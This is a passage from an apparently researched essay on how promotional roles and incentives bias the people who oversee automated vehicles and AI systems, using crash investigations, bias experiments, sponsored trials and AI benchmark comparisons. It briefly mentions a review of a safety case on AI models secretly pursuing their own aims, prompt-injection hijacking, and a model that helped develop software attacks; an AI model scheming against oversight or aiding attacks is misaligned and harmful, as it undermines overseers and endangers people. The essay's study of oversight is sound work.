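If the safety operator stops looking after passengers, someone or something else has to do it. *Automated Passenger Services* (Knightley and Avis, 2024), a report by the British transport research company TRL, lists 66 duties that ordinary bus, coach and private-hire drivers have besides driving. Many of these duties would remain if the vehicle drove itself.

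Thirty-eight of the 66 duties concern safety or physical access, such as checking that everyone is steady before the vehicle pulls away and noticing a fire or a fight. Another 11 concern service quality, and nine concern information. Even if all 20 counted as promotion, they would make up less than a third of the list. Knightley and Avis judged that 21 of the duties, including being "a friendly face", would be difficult or impossible to carry out without a person on board, at least for now.

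Thirty of these duties arise while passengers are boarding, when the vehicle is normally standing still. Nine arise during the journey, and another 15 can arise at any time. A rule that limited conversation to stops would therefore leave many kinds of passenger work unaffected. However, the list does not show how long each type of duty takes, and a single passenger can ask questions for the whole journey.

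### The Las Vegas collision

On 8 November 2017, a truck backed into an automated shuttle in Las Vegas on the shuttle's first day of carrying the public. Nobody was hurt. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle* (2019). The shuttle's attendant had both passenger and safety duties. According to the manufacturer's training booklet, he had to welcome passengers, check that the vehicle was working, report errors, and protect people inside and outside it. He also started the automated mode and operated the doors.

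The attendant saw the truck reversing towards an alley ahead. The shuttle had detected it at 45 metres and began to slow down at 30 metres. When the shuttle was 3.1 metres from the truck and moving at less than 1 mile per hour, the attendant pressed the emergency stop as a precaution. The truck kept moving, so the attendant waved at its driver and struck the window with his palm, and the passengers waved too. Eleven seconds after the shuttle stopped, the truck's front tyre hit it.

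The emergency stop switched off the motor and applied the brakes, but by then the shuttle needed to back away or sound its horn. Both required a hand-held controller, which was in a closed storage space at one end of the cabin. The attendant told investigators that he had thought about moving the shuttle manually but had very little time. He also said that manual mode was not meant for emergencies, which was also the policy of Keolis, the company that ran the shuttle. Yet Keolis had told federal regulators that the trained person on board would be in a position to take control if needed.

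The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the truck driver's decision to back into the alley and his expectation that the shuttle would stop far enough away to let him finish. The one contributing factor it named was the attendant "not being in a position to take manual control" in an emergency. It did not cite his duties to passengers, and there is no sign that they distracted him, since he noticed the truck in good time and tried several ways to prevent the collision. After the crash, Keolis told attendants to take the controller out at the start of each trip and keep it available.

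If the attendant had been holding the controller, he could have sounded the horn, although the investigators did not claim that this would have prevented the collision. The case shows that an attentive overseer with a working stop button may still lack the right means to respond. An employer that tests only whether attendants notice hazards would miss this problem.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself with one operator in the driver's seat and no passengers. The National Transportation Safety Board's full report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), covers the operator's behaviour and how Uber managed its operators.

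The automated system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, according to the investigators' account quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News' *plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. It tracked her until the crash but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it detected that a collision was imminent, it could no longer avoid one within the braking limits Uber had set.

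The operator should have covered for this failure, but she had spent 34% of the trip glancing at her phone, according to the technology site SiliconANGLE (2019). She last looked down at it about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before impact. That single look away used up nearly all the time she had to react, as the long conversations did in the earlier calculation. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

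The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was "visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". Her lawyers later disputed part of this, saying she had been reading work messages on a company phone and only listening to the television programme streaming on her own. She was not promoting the car to anyone in either account. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

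The investigators also blamed Uber for assessing risks inadequately, overseeing its operators ineffectively and doing too little about automation complacency. In their view, all three came from a poor safety culture. Other factors they named were the pedestrian's impairment, her crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of vehicle testing.

Uber originally put two operators in each car and encouraged them to report colleagues who broke the safety rules. In October 2017, five months before the crash, it cut the number to one, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. The company banned operators from using phones while driving and had a policy of checking video and logs at random, but it could not give investigators any records showing whether or when it had checked for phone use.

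A second operator might have told the first to put the phone away, or seen the pedestrian. Uber returned to two operators when it resumed testing on public roads. The British minibus operators who felt ready to work alone had not had an accident that might make them reconsider, and neither had Uber's managers when they removed the second operator.

Responsibility also extends beyond the person in the seat. In *Work with AI and Work for AI* (2023), Mengdi Chu and colleagues interviewed 26 safety drivers in China about working with imperfect automated vehicles. The drivers described coping with defective software and adjusting their view of what the vehicle could do. Chu and colleagues argue that these workers must bear risks that build up elsewhere in the industry. This fits the Tempe case, where the company chose the staffing and supervision but the operator faced the criminal charge.

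Passengers don't always keep an overseer alert, as Tesla's robotaxi service has shown. This weakens one possible argument for the double role, which is that an attendant who has passengers to talk to, and knows they can see her, might behave better than the Uber operator, who was alone.

### Tesla's safety monitors

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides to invited passengers in Austin, Texas, on 22 June 2025. An employee called a safety monitor sat in the front passenger seat, with the steering wheel and pedals out of normal reach. The monitor could use the touch screen to make the car pull over or stop in its lane. Passengers' videos also showed monitors keeping a hand near the door-release button, which led many observers to suspect that the button could stop the car too.

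Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, presented the monitors as a temporary precaution. Before the launch, he said the company was being "super paranoid about safety", and he later wrote that the monitors were there for the first few months to be extra safe. Critics replied that a safety monitor should sit at the controls. In their view, the empty driver's seat was for show, because it made the car look driverless in photographs and videos even though a person was still overseeing it.

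Tesla's arrangements elsewhere partly support the critics. In September 2025, the company moved monitors in Austin into the driver's seat for trips that used motorways. In the San Francisco Bay Area, where it had no permit to carry passengers without a driver, the employee sat behind the wheel from the start. So Tesla accepted that full controls were useful, or at least necessary, in some conditions. It may still have had reasons other than publicity for choosing the passenger seat. It may have judged that a stop command was enough on slower streets, and a passenger-seat monitor would also have allowed it to test how the car coped when nobody could steer.

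If the critics are right, the company's interest in promoting the car weakened oversight without adding any promotional duties to the monitor's job. Because of how the company wanted the car to look, even a monitor who never spoke to a passenger would have had fewer ways to intervene. An employer looking for double roles should therefore examine where the overseer sits and what they can reach, as well as their duties.

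Later in 2025, a passenger in the Bay Area filmed a Tesla employee who appeared to be asleep behind the wheel. The video can't show how common this was, but the passenger's presence was apparently not enough to keep this employee awake. That is unsurprising given the research on how sleepy people become when they supervise a self-driving vehicle.

In January 2026, Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin without a safety monitor in some of its cars. It introduced these cars gradually, alongside others that still had monitors, and videos showed other Tesla vehicles following some of the cars without monitors. Removing the monitor ends that person's conflict of roles, but Tesla still decides when to do so, and it wants to show that its cars can drive themselves.

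### The missing comparison

No published study has compared the same attendants, on the same route, with and without a duty to promote the vehicle. Of the two accidents investigated, one involved an attentive attendant with passengers to look after, and the other a distracted operator with none. If anything, this is evidence against the idea that passenger duties cause accidents, but two cases are too few to show how often either kind of overseer fails.

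Some of the field projects had nearly what such a study would need. The British operators worked in pairs and regularly swapped jobs on the same bus. Fox and Martelaro recorded video and eye-tracking data in their research on shuttles and driver-assistance systems. A company could add paired staff and these recordings to the planted-fault test described earlier. A colleague would answer the questions on trips where the attendant only watches. On the other trips, the recordings would show how long the attendant looks away from the road.

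The company would have to assign trips to each condition at random. Comparing minutes with and without conversation would not be enough, because the passengers in Kelheim and Kronach asked questions after the bus had stopped unexpectedly. Conversation would therefore coincide with trouble even if it caused none.

An attendant who has explained hundreds of times why the vehicle is safe might gradually become less willing to believe that it is unsafe, even while still watching the road. Eye-tracking would reveal little about this change.

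## Judgement: how taking a side changes what an honest overseer sees

When a shuttle brakes late at a crossing, somebody has to decide whether that was a fault or ordinary caution, and an attendant who reassures passengers every day is well practised at explaining such moments charitably. **Motivated reasoning** occurs when a person's wish for a certain conclusion influences how they reach it. Ziva Kunda reviewed the research in 1990 and concluded that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can find enough reasons to convince a neutral observer. The effect should therefore be greatest where the evidence is ambiguous, as it often is with AI systems.

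### How motivated reasoning works

Taking a side first affects which evidence a person looks for. Suppose a transit agency asks whether a shuttle brakes reliably. An overseer who believes in the shuttle may start with the thousands of trips that went smoothly, while a sceptic starts with the complaints. Both are reading genuine records, but if each stops looking once they feel sure, they will give the agency different answers.

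People also test unwelcome evidence more strictly. In 1992 Peter Ditto and David Lopez gave students a strip of paper that supposedly tested their saliva for an enzyme deficiency. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Students who believed an unchanged strip meant they had the deficiency waited longer for a change, and were more likely to repeat the test, than students who believed it meant they were healthy.

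Repeating a test after an odd result is good practice, but it creates a bias if the evaluator repeats only the tests whose results they dislike. Suppose an unsafe system has a 30% chance of passing a test by luck. If the evaluator accepts every pass but repeats every failed test once and goes by the second result, the system's chance of passing rises to 51% (30% on the first attempt, plus 30% of the remaining 70%). The evaluator may have had a decent reason for each repeat, such as a dirty sensor.

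Then somebody has to settle the doubtful cases. Suppose 1,000 test runs include 20 clear failures and 20 that could go either way, and the rule allows at most 30 failures. An evaluator who counts 5 of the doubtful runs as failures reaches 25 and passes the system. Another who counts 15 reaches 35 and fails it. They agree about every clear case, and nobody could prove either of them wrong about any doubtful one.

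An overseer can do all this without lying. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) use the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest can compromise professionals without their noticing. Asking such an overseer to promise objectivity does little, because they already believe they are objective.

### Assigning people a side

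Court records can't show whether taking a side biases an expert, because lawyers look for experts who already lean their way. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* describes how the psychologist Daniel Murrie avoided this problem by simulating a case. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files. They led some to believe that the prosecution had hired them, and others that the defence had.

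The experts scored each offender on two established measures of risk. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest difference for any offender was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 80% of the prosecution's experts would score that offender above the defence experts' average. The gap was wider on the measure that left more to the scorer's judgement, which suggests the effect could be large for an open question like whether an AI system is safe enough. However, Murrie and colleagues describe the effect in only some of the experts.

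The researchers later sent participants their scores to compare, but the experts still didn't recognise the bias in themselves, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* cites surveys in which forensic evaluators saw more bias in their colleagues than in themselves and named willpower and introspection as ways to correct it.

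Lawyers' choice of experts may still add to the effect in practice. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* raises the possibility that experts are biased before they are hired. Employers of AI overseers can also select for partiality, as the Oxfordshire bus company perhaps did when it looked for operators with a positive attitude to the trial.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether people can stop favouring their side when they are paid to be accurate. They put 112 people into groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. Everyone read the same information about a company for sale. The agents first advised their clients on the price, then privately told the experimenters what they thought the company was worth. They earned a bonus if this private estimate was within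 $3 million of a panel of professors' valuation of $14 million.

The sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The gap was about 1.2 standard deviations, although both groups had read the same papers and stood to gain from accuracy. Giving agents a share in their client's success did not significantly change these private valuations, and agents on a flat fee also took sides. So removing an overseer's sales bonus may not remove the bias.

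The agents knew that their role had influenced them but badly underestimated by how much. The buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million on average, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors' figure. In another experiment with 112 different people, 57% of the agents bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% of the valuations were that close.

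The agents had also seen their clients' own valuations, and seeing a number can shift a person's estimate towards it even if they have no side. The difference between the two sides remained when Moore and colleagues adjusted for this. An overseer who reads the developers' assessment of a system before forming their own may be influenced both by that assessment and by having a side.

The effect was smaller among professionals. In another of the experiments, 139 auditors judged five accounting problems that the rules did not clearly settle. Those who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, against 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The two groups' own valuations of the disputed items did not differ to a statistically significant degree. These auditors had good reason to be careful, because they had recently left Arthur Andersen,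 an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the title of their consent form included the word "bias". They were also given a side only by a few words in the instructions, whereas an overseer with a promotional role has one every working day.

### Staying with a failing choice

Overseers who chose or built a system also have their own past decision to defend. In a 1976 experiment, Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play the financial vice-president of a company. Some of them chose which of two divisions should get research money, and the others were told that somebody else had chosen. Staw then told them how the chosen division had performed and asked them to divide another $20 million between the two. When the first choice had gone badly, students who had made it themselves gave that division about $13 million on average, and students who had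 inherited it gave about $9.4 million, an effect psychologists call **escalation of commitment**.

Other researchers have had trouble repeating the result. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, found partial support. The evidence that people defend their own failing choices is therefore weaker than the evidence that they favour a side.

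A 1988 workplace study by David Schoorman comes closer to an overseer's position. He compared supervisors' ratings of clerical staff in a large public organisation. Supervisors who had helped hire an employee and agreed with the decision rated that employee higher than supervisors who had taken no part. Those who had opposed the hiring gave lower ratings. But Schoorman couldn't assign employees to supervisors at random, and people may work better for a manager who wanted them.

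### An alarm for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. Epic, a company that sells software for electronic patient records, built a model that uses those records to warn hospital staff which patients are at risk. Researchers measure such a model by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

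Epic reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and got 0.63. At the alert setting they tested, it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Other researchers have tested it since, and Epic has released a second version.

| Version and test | AUROC |
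|---|---|
| First version, Epic's own figures | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| First version, Wong and colleagues | 0.63 |
| First version, three outside studies combined | 0.65 |
| First version, range across outside tests | 0.47 to 0.83 |
| Second version, four US health systems | 0.82 to 0.92 |

The combined figure comes from *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, which also found that results differed enormously between hospitals. The range comes from *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

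A gap like this can arise even if Epic's staff judged their own product fairly, because a model usually does worse on patients unlike those it learned from. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a review of deep-learning systems in medicine, most of which performed worse on outside data. Almost a quarter of the studies reported a drop of more than 0.10.

The result also depends on which risk scores researchers count. Wong and colleagues' figure rose from 0.63 to 0.80, within Epic's range, when they included scores from up to three hours after sepsis had begun. A warning that late is of little use, so the stricter count seems right, but a developer who used the looser one would report a much better figure without inventing any data.

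Epic's figures for other models have held up better. Epic reported 0.73 for a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital, and five outside studies found 0.70. The second sepsis model also did well in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, although it raised many false alarms and its accuracy varied between hospitals. The sepsis case is a good reason to test a system where people will use it, but it can't show how much of the original gap, if any, came from motivated reasoning.

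### Trials with a sponsor

Medicine has far more evidence on whether results depend on who pays. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes a 2017 review by Cochrane, a network that produces systematic reviews of medical research. The review combined 75 studies that together compared more than 8,000 trials. Industry-sponsored trials were 27% more likely than others to report that a product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. They were no worse on most standard measures of quality and did better on blinding. An earlier version of the review, summarised in *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*, also found that industry-sponsored trials were less likely to detect harms.

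Careless methods therefore can't explain much of the difference. Companies may fund only drugs that already look promising, or test them against a weak alternative. Either would produce more successes without anyone misreading the data. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found favourable results in 92.1% of trials funded by industry alone, compared with 80.1% of those where industry shared the cost. That gap could also reflect the choice of projects, because companies may find partners for the riskier ones.

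*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found a different pattern in animal research on statins, which lower cholesterol. Studies without industry money measured larger benefits, yet 18 of the 19 industry-sponsored studies drew conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of the 28 others. The samples are small and the difference in conclusions could be due to chance, but the pattern is what we would expect if sponsorship affected how researchers interpreted their results more than the results themselves.

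Medical AI has this problem too. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found 131 studies of commercial systems that analyse images of the eye. Researchers independent of the manufacturer carried out only 38% of them.

### Developers' scores for their own models

AI companies test their models on standard sets of tasks, called benchmarks, and publish the scores when they release a model. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run, and found that only eight included a third-party evaluation.

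Recent comparisons disagree about how much developers' scores favour their own models. *Close, But How Close?* (2026), from SPAR, a programme for new AI safety researchers, matched 194 scores from developers with independent scores for the same model and benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average, and American and Chinese companies did not differ significantly. The project deserves some caution because its methodology page, *How We Built This*, describes a gap of 0.2 points as typical, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 5.0, and mentions an audit that found 27 problems with the method.

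The research organisation Epoch AI reran a test of graduate-level science questions on one leading model from each of eight developers. None of the published scores differed significantly from Epoch's. A single comparison could miss a gap of four or five points, but the seven scores that came from the developers were only about one point higher than Epoch's on average. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tested whether models' apparent capability differed between benchmarks that leading developers publicise and those they don't. The difference was small and not statistically significant.

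A developer can also report every score correctly and still give too good an impression by choosing which tests to report. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report, the model was about level with American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, some of which are not public, it was level with one released eight months earlier. Yet when CAISI repeated one of DeepSeek's tests, it got the same result.

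CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a similar gap in software engineering for another Chinese model. The developer, Z.ai, had published no results on the model's safeguards or its resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 never refused to help develop working attacks on software but was probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models, so unpublished results are not necessarily bad ones. CAISI also has a side, since it is an American agency comparing Chinese models with American ones.

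Test conditions explain some of these gaps too. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower in mathematics when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. Epoch AI once measured 55% for a Claude model that Anthropic had put at 65%, and attributed the difference to the settings. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) studied embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search. Most of the published scores were above the same models' median across a range of plausible prompts. A developer can arrive at such a score innocently, by trying several prompts and reporting the one that worked best, but this biases the result upward, much as repeating only the tests that went badly would.

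These comparisons are mostly about what models can do. Judging whether a model is safe takes more interpretation, so it may be more open to bias. But nobody has yet compared large numbers of developers' safety judgements with independent ones.

### Declaring the conflict

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in 2005 with jars of coins. Estimators saw a jar briefly from a distance and guessed its value with help from an adviser who had examined it closely. Advisers who earned more when the estimator guessed accurately suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the estimator guessed high suggested about $20 if the estimator didn't know this and about $24 if the estimator did. Estimators allowed for the disclosed conflict, but not enough, and their guesses were higher with disclosure than without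 it.

The advisers may have felt that a warning entitled them to exaggerate, or they may have expected the estimators to discount what they said. Professionals can react similarly. *Does Disclosure of Conflict of Interest Increase or Decrease Bias?* (Jamal, Marshall and Tan, 2016) reports an experiment in which disclosure increased experienced valuers' bias in favour of the current client when the conflict aligned with that client's interests.

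Later studies have found conditions in which disclosure helps. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein reported in 2014 that when advisers had to disclose any conflict of interest but could avoid having one, they tended to avoid it and gave better advice. In 2019 Sah found that disclosure reduced bias where professional norms clearly put the client first, because it reminded advisers of those norms.

An overseer whose contract includes promotional work can't avoid the conflict by giving up only one of the two roles. If the overseer declares the conflict, the agency or the public will know to treat the overseer's reports with caution, but they can't tell from the declaration whether a particular report is too favourable, or by how much. Disclosure is more useful before an appointment, when a candidate can still sell shares or turn down the promotional duties.

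### Blinding and preset pass marks

Blinding keeps an evaluator from knowing which result would suit their side. Some clinical trials allow a direct test of its effect because one assessor knew which patients had received the treatment and another did not. Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues combined 21 such trials in 2012. For outcomes that called for judgement, the assessors who knew exaggerated the treatment's effect, measured as an odds ratio, by 36% on average. A much larger study, published in 2020, compared whole trials with and without blinding and found no average difference. Other differences between those trials could have hidden the effect, so the two results don't necessarily conflict, but the usual size of the effect remains uncertain.

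An attendant on board knows which shuttle they are riding in, but a colleague who classifies video clips of doubtful braking doesn't need to know whether a clip shows the new software, the old software or a human driver. Evaluators of a language model can likewise grade its answers mixed with those of older and rival models, with the names removed. They may recognise a model from its style, so the organiser should ask them afterwards to guess which model wrote each answer, and treat the blinding as failed if they guess well.

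Setting the pass mark before anyone sees the results limits what the evaluator can do with doubtful cases. The test plan has to state what counts as a failure, how many failures the system may have, and when to repeat a test. In the earlier example of 1,000 runs, a rule that every doubtful run counts as a failure would have given both evaluators 40 failures. CAISI fixed its set of benchmarks before it tested DeepSeek's model, so it could not drop those the model did well on.

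Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined how planning outcomes in advance affected the results of large American trials on heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only two did. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because ordinary care had also improved, leaving less room for new treatments to help.

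Setting the pass mark before testing doesn't stop it from being too low. If the people who want to release a system also choose the mark, they can effectively decide the result before the first test. No plan can foresee every hazard, so the evaluator also needs to be free to fail a system for a reason the plan doesn't list. If a system misses the mark and is passed anyway, someone without a promotional role should have to explain why.

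### Supplying evidence and judging it

The best reason to let overseers also promote a system is still that insiders know its faults, some of which outsiders miss. According to *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), outside evaluators mostly test AI models after the company has added safeguards, so they can't see what the model would do if the safeguards failed.

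*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims of its own. Six outsiders spent about a day a week for three months on the review. They couldn't tell whether the argument had played any part in the decision to release the model, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or the whole of Google.

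Even so, the reviewers found a weakness in one of the argument's main premises, that a model would need exceptional stealth to do severe harm. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty software update sent millions of orders to the market within 45 minutes, although nobody had concealed anything. Anyone willing to look for cases that would break the argument could have raised this objection without inside knowledge.

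The people who know a system's faults and the people who decide how much those faults matter can be different. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports after the company gave it the unredacted text and answered more than two dozen questions. In another review, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as negative.

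The same division of work would suit May Mobility's operations specialist, who investigates accident reports and also represents the company to the public. The specialist could gather the video, the vehicle's logs and the passengers' accounts, and add anything they know about similar incidents. A colleague who doesn't represent the company publicly could then classify the incident using written criteria. The specialist could still influence the classification by choosing what to hand over, so the company would need to decide in advance which records go into every file, including records from trips with no complaints.

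## Incentives: what the overseer is rewarded for

A shuttle company can easily count the demonstrations an attendant gives and the passengers who praise the attendant in a survey, but not the hazards the attendant noticed in time. If the company rewards what it can count, even an attendant with sound judgement has a reason to put the passengers ahead of watching for hazards. The reward may be a bonus, a manager's praise, a better job next year or, for staff at an AI company, a rise in the value of their shares.

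### One worker, two tasks

Economists have studied this problem in schools. Supporters of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of whatever the tests measured. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) showed mathematically how the opponents could be right, because pay affects how people divide their attention between duties as well as how hard they work. The paper describes a teacher in South Carolina who gave her geography classes the answers to a statewide test in 1989 to improve her own performance rating.

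A small version of their model, with invented numbers, fits an overseer who also promotes the system. Let *a* be the effort the overseer puts into promotion and *s* the effort put into watching. The cost of this effort to the overseer is

½*a*² + ½*s*² + *k* × *a* × *s*.

The squared terms make each extra bit of effort more tiring than the last. *k* measures how the tasks affect each other. If *k* is positive, work on one makes the other harder, as when an attendant who has talked all morning struggles to concentrate on the road. The overseer earns *b* for each unit of promotion and *c* for each unit of watching, and chooses the efforts that maximize total reward minus cost.

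A little more watching earns *c* and costs *s* + *k* × *a*, so the overseer adds more until the two are equal. The same reasoning applies to promotion, which gives two equations:

*c* = *s* + *k* × *a*

*b* = *a* + *k* × *s*

Rearranging the equation for *b* gives *a* = *b* − *k* × *s*. Substituting this into the equation for *c* gives

*s* = (*c* − *k* × *b*) / (1 − *k*²).

By the same steps, *a* = (*b* − *k* × *c*) / (1 − *k*²). These formulas hold when *k* is between −1 and 1 and neither effort is negative. The reward for promotion, *b*, has a minus sign in the formula for watching, *s*, so raising *b* reduces *s* when *k* is positive. The reward for watching is 0.5 throughout the table.

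| Reward for promotion (*b*) | Promotion effort if *k* = 0.5 | Watching effort if *k* = 0.5 | Watching effort if *k* = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.33 |

With *k* at 0.5, watching falls from 0.5 to 0.33 and then to 0 as the promotion reward rises to 1, even though the reward for watching stays the same. The overseer's total effort doubles from 0.5 to 1, so a manager might notice only that the employee has become keener. To restore watching to 0.5 with the promotion reward still at 1, the employer would have to raise the reward for watching from 0.5 to 0.875. Cutting the promotion reward below 0.25 would not increase watching further, because the overseer already stops promoting at 0.25.

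The last column shows the opposite case, where each task makes the other easier. The leaders in Swedish primary care who urged staff to use an AI triage tool also heard about its mistakes, so promoting the tool may have helped them oversee it. In this case, rewarding promotion also increases watching. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly argue that test bonuses for teachers are a better idea if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach pupils to think. The driving experiments suggest that *k* is positive for an attendant who talks while the shuttle is moving, but it could well be negative for someone who trains colleagues between shifts.

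### Why good watching is hard to reward

It is hard to fix this conflict by paying more for good oversight, because when oversight succeeds, usually nothing visible happens. Suppose a hazard that only the attendant can catch arises on average once in 200 shifts, or roughly a year's work, and a bonus is paid for each accident-free year. A careful attendant who misses one such hazard in ten has about a 90% chance of earning the bonus, and a careless attendant who misses half still has about a 61% chance.

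In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, people who dislike risk want extra pay when their income depends partly on luck. The extra amount is ½ × *r* × *c*² × *σ*², where *r* measures their dislike of risk, *c* is the rate of reward for watching, and *σ*² is the variance of the random error in the measure of their work. Doubling the reward for watching therefore quadruples this extra pay, and the noisier the measure, the smaller the reward worth offering.

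Other ways of measuring how well an attendant watches also create problems. An attendant who earns a bonus for each emergency stop will make needless ones, and an attendant who loses a bonus for each reported incident may stop reporting them. Planted faults are a better measure, but they reward attendants only for noticing the kinds of fault the company thought to plant.

Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that an employer who can't measure one of a worker's two duties may do best not to reward results on the other either. For example, the owner of a house under renovation could offer the builder a bonus for finishing on time, but the builder would then spend less time on attention to detail and helpful advice, which the owner values but can't easily measure. A fixed price avoids this. The argument assumes that people will willingly do some work without a bonus, and will divide it as the employer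 asks so long as neither task pays extra. That seems a fair description of many attendants and safety researchers, who presumably don't want accidents. An employer can therefore protect the work of watching by paying a salary that doesn't depend on how well the promotion goes, without adding a safety bonus.

### Keeping tempting work away from the overseer

Holmstrom and Milgrom also asked when an employer should forbid side activities, such as personal phone calls in office hours. They assumed that banning an activity is easier than limiting it to a share of the working day, such as 2%. In their model, the harder it is to measure performance in the main job, the more side activities the employer should ban. A salesperson on commission can have more freedom than a clerk on a fixed wage, because the commission gives the salesperson a reason to keep working.

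An employer can have reason to forbid one activity and allow another, even if the forbidden one is worth more at every level of effort, because workers are more likely to overdo it. A shuttle company could therefore consider demonstrations valuable and still keep its safety operators out of them. The comparison is loose because the side activities in the model benefit only the worker, whereas the company also gains from demonstrations.

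With two workers, the employer in the model does best by giving one the tasks that are easy to measure and the other the tasks that are hard to measure. The worker with measurable tasks gets stronger incentives and works harder. On a shuttle, the company might base part of an ambassador's pay on passenger surveys and give the safety operator a plain salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that they assumed an employer could divide work freely into many small tasks, which real employers often can't. For example, telling passengers to hold on before a sharp stop is both customer service and safety work.

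Some evidence suggests that companies behave as the model predicts. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research which found that American electronics companies tended to employ their own salespeople, instead of using independent agents, where each person's sales were hard to measure. This finding doesn't show whether the choice made their staff work better.

### Paying people to take sides

Overseers also have to look for evidence, and rewards affect which evidence they look for. Suppose a transit agency must decide whether to extend a trial shuttle service, withdraw it or leave it as it is. The agency can't tell how thoroughly an investigator has searched, so it links the investigator's pay to its final decision, which everyone can see. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) examined in *Advocates* why it is hard to motivate a single investigator this way. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) explain in *Sequential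 Advocacy* that the main reason is that conflicting pieces of evidence cancel each other out. If an investigator finds equally good arguments for extending and withdrawing the service, the agency has no more reason to change it than if the investigator had found nothing.

In a simplified version, the investigator earns *w* if the agency changes the service in either direction and nothing if it doesn't. A search for either kind of evidence succeeds with probability *x*. Searching only for evidence in favour of extension therefore earns *x* × *w* on average. Searching for evidence of danger as well helps if the first search failed and the other succeeds, which has probability *x*(1 − *x*). It hurts if both succeed, which has probability *x*². The average gain from the extra search is the difference between the two,

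*x*(1 − 2*x*) × *w*.

If *x* is 0.4, the investigator expects to earn 0.4*w* from searching one side, and searching the other side as well adds only 0.08*w*. If *x* is 0.5 or higher, the second search adds nothing to the expected reward or reduces it, so no reward of this kind will produce a balanced investigation.

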